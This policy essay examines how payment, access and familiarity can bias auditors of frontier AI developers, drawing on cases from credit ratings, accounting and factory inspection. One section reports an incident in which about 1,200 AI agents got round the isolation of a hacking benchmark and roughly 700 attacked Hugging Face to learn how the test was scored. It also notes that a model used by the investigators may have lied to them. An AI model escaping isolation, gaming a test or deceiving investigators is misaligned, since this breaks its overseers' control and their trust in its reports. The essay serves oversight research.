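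Strict standards can also make auditors worse at their jobs. An auditor with a 200-item checklist has little time to follow up an odd remark in an interview, and can't easily be blamed for missing something that wasn't on it.

Loose standards avoid this but let developers shop around. Suppose five licensed auditors would each use a different method to assess a developer with borderline safeguards. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of approving the safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5). The developer can read the auditors' published methods and hire the auditor whose method it guesses will suit it, without bribing anyone or hiding anything.

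The auditors' methods would overlap in reality, so the true figure would be lower. But the problem might get worse over time, because an auditor who lost several clients to a more lenient rival would notice why and might become more lenient too.

A sensible compromise would standardise the conditions of the audit but leave most of the testing to the auditor's judgement. Every auditor would get the same minimum access, choose their own samples, cover the whole company and use the same form of report. They would all run a small set of common tests, which would let regulators compare developers and spot auditors whose results are unusually favourable. They would spend most of their time on tests of their own choosing and explain those choices in writing. The common tests would need regular replacement, and auditors would have to keep the questions secret from developers.

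This would cost more than either extreme, because someone has to maintain the tests and experts have to read the explanations. A developer could still prefer whichever auditor uses that freedom most leniently, and how far the auditor gives in to that preference depends partly on who pays the auditor.

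## How payment by the audited company can bias an audit

Under most laws and bills on AI audits, the developer chooses its own verifier and usually pays it, which AI Frontiers calls a key design flaw. Companies also normally hire the accountants who audit their books, and bond issuers normally pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

There is a practical reason for having the audited company pay. Many people can use an audit report, but few will pay for something they can read free once somebody else has bought it. A company that needs an audit can't avoid paying in this way. American credit rating agencies originally charged investors, but they switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, at about the time when cheap photocopying let investors pass ratings around (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

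### From hiring to reappointment

Suppose a developer needs a yearly assessment of its safeguards against hacking. It compares the licensed verifiers' methods and prices, turns down one that wants three months and access to the developer's incident records, and hires one that would spend two weeks trying a fixed list of attacks.

Even so, the verifier finds that a patient attacker can get round the filters in a day. The developer's staff see a draft and should have a chance to correct mistakes, since they know the system better than any outsider. But they also argue that the verifier should call the problem a "limitation" instead of a "serious weakness", because a fix is due next month. That argument might be reasonable, but the verifier has to decide how far to give way, knowing that the same people will soon decide whether to renew its contract.

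An auditor can usually be lenient without lying. It can accept an explanation without checking it, stop testing a day early, or choose the milder of two defensible words. Becker and Milbourn interpret their evidence on credit ratings in this way. They think that quality declined at the margin, not that the agencies set out to deceive anyone.

Bans on fees that depend on an audit's result, like the one in California's SB 813, still leave auditors under pressure to favour the developer, because the developer decides which auditor to pay next year.

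### When leniency pays

A little arithmetic shows how large this incentive can be. Let m be the yearly profit that a verifier makes from one client. Money next year is worth somewhat less than money today, so the verifier multiplies it by a discount factor, d, for each year it has to wait. If the client would otherwise stay indefinitely, the future profits are worth

m·d + m·d² + m·d³ + … = m·d/(1 − d)

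With a profit of $2 million a year and a discount factor of 0.9, this comes to $18 million.

Let q be the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report. If the developer would certainly renew after a favourable report but would have only an even chance of renewing after an adverse one, q is 0.5. An honest adverse report then costs the verifier an average of $9 million in future profits.

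Leniency also has a cost, because somebody might discover it. Let p be the chance of that, and L the total penalty, including fines, damages and the loss of other business. A verifier that cares only about money gains from leniency when

q·m·d/(1 − d) > p·L

If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $90 million, or 45 times the yearly profit from the client, to deter leniency. Most people would not trust a verifier that earned an extra $1.5 million for each pass, but in this example the prospect of renewal is worth six times as much.

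The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|
| None | $90 million |
| An adverse report adds only a 10 per cent chance of losing the client | $18 million |
| The chance of discovery is 50 per cent | $18 million |
| The chance of discovery is 1 per cent | $900 million |
| The verifier also sells consulting, and makes $10 million a year from the client | $450 million |
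| The penalty comes ten years after the audit | $258 million |

The example probably overstates the value of a client, since few contracts last forever. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that the client would leave for unrelated reasons, the penalty needed would fall to about $43 million. Many auditors also care about doing the job properly and would refuse to be lenient even when it was profitable, but a regulator can't easily tell which ones.

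The condition also implies that the power to end the contract matters more than who pays. If the developer paid the fee but could neither choose nor dismiss the verifier, q would be zero and the verifier would have nothing to gain from pleasing the developer. But q could stay at 0.5 even with a charity paying, if the developer still picked the verifier every year.

For a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act, the main penalty would be the loss of its licence, and the size of that penalty depends on how many clients it has. Suppose it has n clients, each as profitable as the one in the example. Losing the licence would cost it n times $18 million. The profit and the discount factor then appear on both sides and cancel out, so leniency pays whenever

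q > p·n

With the same q and p, the verifier needs more than five clients before the threat of revocation outweighs the threat of losing one client. Few companies would count as very large developers, so many verifiers might have only two or three such clients. For a verifier with two, revocation would be the greater threat only if the chance of discovery were above 25 per cent.

### Shopping for an auditor

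All of this concerns keeping a client. The choice of auditor can bias the result even if no auditor ever gives way to pressure.

Suppose three honest verifiers estimate the chance that a developer's safeguards will fail in the next year at 2, 5 and 8 per cent. The true chance is 5 per cent, so their average is correct. But if the developer can guess which verifier will give the lowest estimate and hires that one, the public will read that the chance is 2 per cent. A larger penalty for leniency wouldn't help, because the hired verifier reported its honest estimate.

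This kind of bias grows as auditors disagree more. Becker and Milbourn describe a theoretical model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex investments lead to more shopping for ratings and a larger bias in the ratings investors see. Frontier AI systems are among the hardest things auditors assess.

Shopping for a favourable opinion works only if the company can keep less favourable ones from being published. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds in the United States mostly can't, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two agencies that long dominated the business, rate essentially all bonds that companies sell to the public. They do this whether or not the company pays, and can work from its published accounts. The issuer of a complicated mortgage-backed security can avoid a rating by withholding the information that an agency would need. A frontier developer is in much the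 same position, since a verifier it doesn't hire can't read its incident records or test its internal models.

A company can also switch auditors after receiving an unfavourable judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* recounts an example from the 1930s, when the chemical company Du Pont wanted to include the value of its large stake in General Motors in its operating income. Auditors at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen refused, Andersen himself backed them, and Du Pont found another auditor.

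### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer some of the best evidence on how payment affects an assessment, because one agency changed who paid it while a close rival did not. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower that has defaulted. A higher grade usually lets the borrower pay less interest.

Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

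S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. This cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Comparing both agencies' ratings of the same bonds is a good design, because a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers should have affected both. The pattern also fits the conflict of interest well, but part of it could have a more innocent explanation. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies consider an issuer's private information only if the issuer pays. Some of S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low because it had not seen that information, which would matter most for doubtful borrowers. The study is better evidence that payment raised ratings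 than that it made them wrong.

Investors who pay for ratings have their own interests too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor paying them. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a bad rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping around for them but argues that ending issuer payment would not make ratings accurate. An auditor with no wish to please the company can still be careless or mistaken.

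### What more competition did to ratings

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to produce better audits. Many American politicians and regulators hoped competition would also improve credit ratings, and Becker and Milbourn used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, to test that idea.

Fitch's share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. This variation let Becker and Milbourn check whether ratings from Moody's and S&P got better or worse where the two agencies faced more competition, while allowing for differences between industries and changes over time.

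The ratings got worse by every measure the study used. Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and their grades matched the market's pricing of the bonds less closely. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

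Ordinary accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that the task had not become harder. Ratings shopping doesn't explain the result either, since the older agencies rated nearly every bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, and with them the reason to protect it. Competition also gives an unhappy client somewhere else to go, which raises q.

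Other researchers have questioned how much of this is cause and effect. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's growth, considering the rival theory that agencies would not sacrifice their reputations to please issuers. The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

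Hadfield and Clark could reply that rating agencies competed without proper oversight, whereas a licensing authority would stop verifiers from competing on leniency. The study of government bonds gives this some support, because pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. But the safety of competition among verifiers would then depend on how well the licensing authority spots poor work.

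### Consulting, familiarity and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Texan energy company that used partnerships to keep hundreds of millions of dollars of losses off its balance sheet. In February 2001, Andersen executives met to discuss the account. They were worried about the partnerships, especially one run by Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from it. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). They concluded that they could manage the risks and kept Enron as a client.

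David Duncan, the lead auditor, was told in a memo afterwards that the firm should look further into whether the US financial regulator would accept the partnership arrangement. He later told congressional investigators that nobody had done so. In August, Andersen officials heard that an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, had serious concerns about the deals. Enron admitted in November that it had overstated its profits by $586 million, and went bankrupt on 2 December.

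The documents don't prove that the fees decided the matter, since any firm considers both income and risk when it reviews a client. But the executives were comparing the same two things that appear in the leniency condition. If a fifth of the expected $100 million was profit, the client was worth roughly $180 million in future profits at the same discount factor. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.1, a penalty of more than about $900 million should have been enough to keep Andersen strict. Andersen lost almost all of what its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, called a $10 billion organisation.

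The prospect of ruin may have failed to deter the executives because they thought discovery much less likely than 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the penalty would have had to exceed $9 billion. An accounting firm also doesn't decide as a single person would. Berardino said in Andersen's defence that Enron supplied only a fraction of 1 per cent of its fees, but a client of that size can supply most of the work of the partner who runs the account. That partner may lose a career if the client leaves, while the harm from a scandal is spread across thousands of colleagues. A rule that limits how much of a verifier's income comes from one developer could therefore fail to prevent bias if the staff who do the audit depend on that developer for their bonuses and promotions.

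In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), the law professor John Coffee blamed the sale of other services. He said that it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1 per cent of its revenue. But auditors had come to treat the audit as a way to meet senior managers and sell them software and management advice, which paid better. These sales raise m, as in the consulting example in the table. They also give the client a subtler way to punish an auditor. Dismissing the auditor might alarm investors, but few of them would notice if the company bought its next computer system from someone else.

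Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that auditors came to risk less and gain more by going along with misconduct during the 1990s. More companies then had to correct accounts they had already published. Coffee warns that Enron was too unusual to prove a systematic failure by itself. The rise in corrections is better evidence, although other things besides auditors' incentives also changed in that decade.

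Auditors that provide other services to a company can also end up checking their own work. Investigators looked into whether Andersen had helped set up the transactions that hid Enron's debts. A verifier that designed a developer's safety tests and then assessed whether they were adequate would have the same problem, even if it did the design work for free.

Familiarity can also bias an auditor, even without payment. According to the Los Angeles Times, Andersen's staff at Enron carried the company's electronic identity cards, went to its office picnics and wore its golf shirts. People who work together every day tend to trust each other's explanations, and it is unpleasant to write a damning report about someone you had lunch with. Some auditors may also hope to work for the client one day. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* mentions this risk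 for AI assessors. Paying auditors from public funds would do little about either problem.

### Inspections of factories

The Enron case combined large fees, consulting work and familiarity between auditor and client, so it can't show how much each mattered. A study of factory inspections comes closer to separating their effects. Western brands often require their suppliers to pass an inspection for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these inspections, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

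The study compared inspections of the same factory over time, controlling for the number of earlier visits, the team's size and training, and many other factors. Inspectors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, a drop from an average of 6.5 to 5.9. They recorded 4 per cent fewer, or about 6.2, when someone on the team had inspected the factory before.

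The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing company's staff said in interviews that this decision did not depend on how well a factory had performed. But the researchers did not assign payers at random, and they included payment only as a control variable. They also counted the violations that inspectors recorded, without knowing how many there really were. An experiment in Gujarat that changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid is stronger evidence about the effect of payment.

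Still, the effect is probably larger when a company controls the whole process. All the inspectors worked for the same firm, so the 8 per cent doesn't include any effect of shopping for a more lenient firm. The result also held when the researchers left out inspections in which a factory might have chosen its own auditor. Payment may therefore affect an audit even when the audited company has little say over who does it, perhaps because inspectors start to think of whoever pays as their client.

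The finding on returning inspectors has two possible explanations, which the study can't distinguish. The inspectors may have grown friendly with the managers, or they may have kept looking for the same problems as last time and missed new ones. Only the first is a conflict of interest, but sending a new team would help in either case.

Besides payment, the gender mix and training of audit teams also mattered. Teams of men and women recorded 7 per cent more violations than teams of men alone, and better-trained teams recorded more than others. A regulator that dealt only with conflicts of interest would therefore leave other large differences between auditors in place.

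Even an average of 0.6 missed violations can be serious, depending on which ones the inspectors miss. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that caught fire in 2012, weeks after auditors certified that its working conditions met a respected standard. Hundreds of workers died, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

### Whether reputation and liability keep auditors honest

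Auditors can reasonably reply that nobody would pay for their opinion if everyone thought it was for sale, so a firm that protects one client at the expense of the truth risks losing all the others. In the leniency condition, a good reputation makes L very large. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, executives at both Moody's and S&P said that their reputations mattered more than revenue.

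The argument from reputation has some merit. Arthur Andersen built its early reputation partly on incidents like the one with Du Pont, and clients did leave when that reputation collapsed. *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*, from the Mises Institute, reports that at one point after the Enron scandal the firm had lost at least 143 of its 2,311 corporate clients and laid off about 7,000 of its 26,000 employees. But about 94 per cent of its clients had not yet left. Andersen also faced a criminal charge for destroying documents, so we can't tell from its fall what the loss of reputation alone would have done.

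A Japanese case suggests that clients can punish an auditor without destroying the profession. In May 2006, regulators suspended ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of the accounting firm PwC, for two months over its part in a fraud at another company. PwC set up a second, smaller affiliate and eventually closed ChuoAoyama after another fraud came to light. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan studied the case and concluded that clients leave an auditor when its reputation for quality gets worse.

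Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* is sceptical that concern for reputation restrains auditors, because the biggest accounting firms keep getting work after fines and settlements, including from the US government. The insurer AIG kept rehiring PwC even though AIG's shareholders had sued PwC more than once. Only four global firms were left after Andersen's collapse, so a large company that wants to punish its auditor has few alternatives. Frontier AI companies may have even fewer verifiers to choose from.

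Reputation disciplines an auditor well when people can soon tell whether its work was good. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work other researchers have found to improve with competition. Analysts make short-term forecasts, and investors indirectly pay them. A bond may take ten or twenty years to mature, so a bad rating can go unnoticed for years. Verifying the safety of frontier models is more like rating bonds, and errors may go unnoticed even longer because catastrophes are so rare.

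The effect of reputation also depends on whose good opinion the auditor needs. If developers only want a signed report to satisfy the law, a reputation for strictness may drive them away, and the auditor's concern for its reputation would then increase the bias.

New auditors may have less reason to refuse bribes. McLennan and Park present an economic model of auditors who are equally able but differ in whether they start with a reputation for honesty. Under some conditions, the reputable auditors refuse bribes and charge higher fees because they have a reputation to lose, while the others accept bribes because even years of refusing would not earn them one. Licensed AI verifiers would be a new profession, and most would start with little track record. A public body that checked their work and published the results could help honest newcomers build one.

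Liability has some advantages over reputation as a deterrent. A lawsuit gives victims a reason to look for evidence of a bad audit and a legal power to demand it, so liability raises both the chance that a bad audit is discovered and the firm's loss if it is. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so increasing the possible damages beyond that point doesn't deter it any further. When New York sued Ernst & Young over its audits of the failed bank Lehman Brothers, a rough estimate quoted by Marquette University Law School was that the firm could survive damages of about $1 billion, but not much more. A small verifier might go bankrupt at $10 million.

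The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this discipline anyway, because it makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over careless work. The licence would then be the main thing a verifier could lose, and for a verifier with two or three large clients, that loss is too small to deter leniency unless discovery is fairly likely. A regulator can raise the chance of discovery more easily than it can make a small firm worth $90 million. If it thoroughly re-examined half of all assessments and always recognised leniency in them, a penalty of just over $18 million would be enough.

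## Ties between AI evaluators and developers, and rules to limit them

Some of the best-known AI evaluators charge developers nothing, but they still have a reason to be lenient. They can't do their work without the developers' help, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to help with the next.

METR relies on donations. As standard policy, it refuses payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free computing credits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, has also agreed to assess OpenAI without a fee. The evaluators impose this rule on themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or credits, that some decline it, and that it never depends on the result.

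Other evaluators are businesses. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a news report cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

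Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and still prefers the pooled or government money it proposed in June.

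### What developers supply besides fees

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, another version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and supplied a guide to setting up its tools. METR could not have got most of this from anyone else.

Testing also uses a lot of computing power. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up free credits from the model's developer. METR (2026) believes that the thieves saw nothing sensitive. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that nobody noticed for weeks and values the credits at $600,000. That equals Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance.

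Evaluators usually also need the developer's permission to publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. Because communications staff are responsible for the company's image, their review may cover more than trade secrets.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research and to keep the contract's terms confidential. An evaluator under such a contract might need permission even to disclose how limited its access was.

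### How access can bias an evaluator that takes no fee

Suppose donors give an evaluator $10 million a year because it has inside access to four frontier developers. If one developer withdrew access, donations might fall by 10 per cent. In the leniency condition, losing that $1 million a year has the same effect as losing a client that brings in $1 million of profit.

The evaluator's staff might also be lenient for unselfish reasons. They may believe, perhaps correctly, that the public is safer if somebody independent can look inside the company. If blunt criticism might end that access, they have a respectable reason to soften it. Unlike the temptation of a fee, this pressure is strongest for the people who care most about the work.

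An evaluator that loses access to a developer's unreleased models can't easily replace it, because only that developer can grant it. As evaluations improve, evaluators also need more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the recent intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is probably right, but evaluators with that much access would have even more to lose from offending a developer.

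Developers need evaluators too, since a favourable report from a respected critic is more convincing than one from an unknown evaluator. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been quite critical, and Anthropic has still given METR more access. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it, but it is weaker than it looks because outsiders can't see any criticisms that METR toned down or left out.

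### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

The inquiry into that intrusion is the best-documented example of these pressures. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

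OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

The three evaluators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits during six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. This was too much to read in that time, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. OpenAI eventually raised their rate limit for the model tenfold.

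The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, pointed out both this overlap and the free credits. The investigators reported that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using another company's model might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

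OpenAI also influenced what the inquiry covered. It set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. Six days may have been too short to answer some of these questions, but they were also the most likely to embarrass the company.

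The investigators did challenge the evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they listed the gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then sampled 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

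Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the public version in response to OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

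In a footnote, the investigators say they knew, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this "impacted judgment calls", although they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Few auditors in any field admit as much, and the admission makes the report more credible in some ways. It is also direct evidence that the prospect of future access affects what evaluators write. That prospect probably affected the tone more than the findings, since the report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly taking part in a hack. But readers can't compare the report with what the same evaluators would have written if the law had required OpenAI to give them access.

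The credits seem to be a smaller problem than the risk of not being invited back. The investigators had already used the credits and could not have kept them as profit.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. The two companies have done this quite differently, judging by Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

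| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's own tests of whether its models are aligned | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice |
| Length | No end date announced | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
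| Redaction | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

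The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, a METR evaluator at Anthropic can probably look for the records on a company laptop. A Transluce evaluator would have to ask OpenAI for them, and OpenAI would decide whether to share them. Transluce has at least arranged to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

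Apollo could not publish the engineer's remark unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found other proof. One argument for this rule is that staff can be wrong and may speak more freely if they know they won't be quoted. But it also lets the company withhold an awkward fact that only its employees know. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how this limits its own conclusions.

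Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, among other things. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's right to redact is broader. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious limit, because these models are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. Transluce will examine at least one such model and send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

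OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, under rules included in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, but a long one could keep a warning from the public until the model is already in use.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. METR is also assessing OpenAI, and can set its own priorities when it examines the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Both companies therefore control access that METR wants.

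No law requires either company to keep any of these evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and regulators also rotate them.

The pilots are temporary, so OpenAI can stop working with an evaluator without dismissing it. Transluce's six-week pilot will finish around the middle of January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a deeper assessment early that year but have not yet settled the terms, so Transluce may be writing up its findings about OpenAI while negotiating with it for more access.

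### Which tie each safeguard cuts

Other professions have long experience of limiting auditors' ties to their clients. Their main rules each deal with a different tie:

| Safeguard | What it deals with | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the tie | The tie itself |
| Ban on equity | Gains when the developer's shares rise | Fees, access and friendships |
| Cap on income from one client | Fear of losing a large share of revenue | Dependence on access, and on the client within one team |
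| Ban on consulting | Hopes of selling other services, and checking one's own work | Fear of losing the audit |
| Cooling-off period | Loyalty to a recent employer, or hopes of a job with the client | Longer-term friendships and career plans |

None of these rules would stop a developer from denying access to an evaluator it disliked. Preventing that would require a legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers, though the developer would still choose which verifier could use it.

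Disclosure is the least demanding rule, and AI evaluators already disclose a lot. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this with approval but thinks the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, would bar many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic. Disclosure also doesn't let readers tell whether, or how much, such ties affected a report.

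A ban on consulting would cause difficulties for several of today's evaluators. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs and publish findings about them. If it later evaluated a model it had helped debug, it would partly be assessing its own work. But evaluators learn a lot from doing research with developers, and a ban that covered unpaid joint research might make them worse at spotting problems.

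### Why income caps are hard to meet

Accounting rules in several countries set a threshold of 10 or 15 per cent for the share of a firm's income from one audit client. Some require a firm that exceeds it to disclose this or get an extra review, while others require it to give up the client.

If all of a verifier's clients pay the same fee, it needs at least ten clients to meet a 10 per cent cap on the share of income from any one client, and at least seven to meet a 15 per cent cap. If there were six frontier developers, even a single verifier that audited all of them would get about 17 per cent of its income from each and break both caps. If three verifiers shared the work equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each.

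The verifiers would therefore need other income. If each of k frontier clients pays a fee F, and the cap is c (written as a fraction), then the other income, R, must satisfy

R ≥ F·(1/c − k)

For a fee of $3 million a year, this gives:

| Frontier clients | Other income needed, 15% cap | Other income needed, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 million | $27 million |
| 2 | $14 million | $24 million |
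| 4 | $8 million | $18 million |
| 6 | $2 million | $12 million |

If no client could provide more than 10 per cent of a verifier's income, a verifier with two frontier clients would have to earn at least four-fifths of its income elsewhere. It might test AI systems for hospitals and banks, but frontier safety would then be a small part of its work. A nonprofit could make up the difference with donations, although a donor might own shares in a developer.

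Large consulting firms can easily meet the income cap. If all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of around $70 billion. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and its staff could depend heavily on that one client, as Arthur Andersen's Enron team did. An income cap could push out specialist evaluators in favour of large firms with more consulting to sell, unless the regulator also applied it to the team that does the audit.

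Regulators would also have to decide how to count free credits. An evaluator with $3 million in cash income and $400,000 in credits from one developer would get about 12 per cent of its resources from that developer, which is over one cap but under the other. If only fees counted, the figure would be zero. Counting the credits at full price may overstate the developer's gift, since running its own model costs the developer less, but the evaluator would have to pay full price if the gift stopped.

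A strict cap on the share of income a verifier can earn from one client would stop most new firms from opening, because a new firm gets all its income from its first client. A regulator would have to phase the cap in over several years or let a public fund supply part of the income.

### Equity, cooling-off periods and the shortage of experts

Shares can create a larger conflict of interest than a salary. If an evaluator owns $2 million of a developer's stock and a damning report would lower the price by 5 per cent, publishing it would cost that person $100,000. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate.

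That rule is too narrow for an industry with so few competitors. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, so a ban should cover shares in every frontier developer. It would also need an exception for broad investment funds, because almost any pension fund that tracks the stock market includes Alphabet.

The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and may have been paid partly in shares. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, they may be unable to sell those shares when they want to. A verifier that hired only people with no shares and no recent job at a developer would exclude many of its best candidates.

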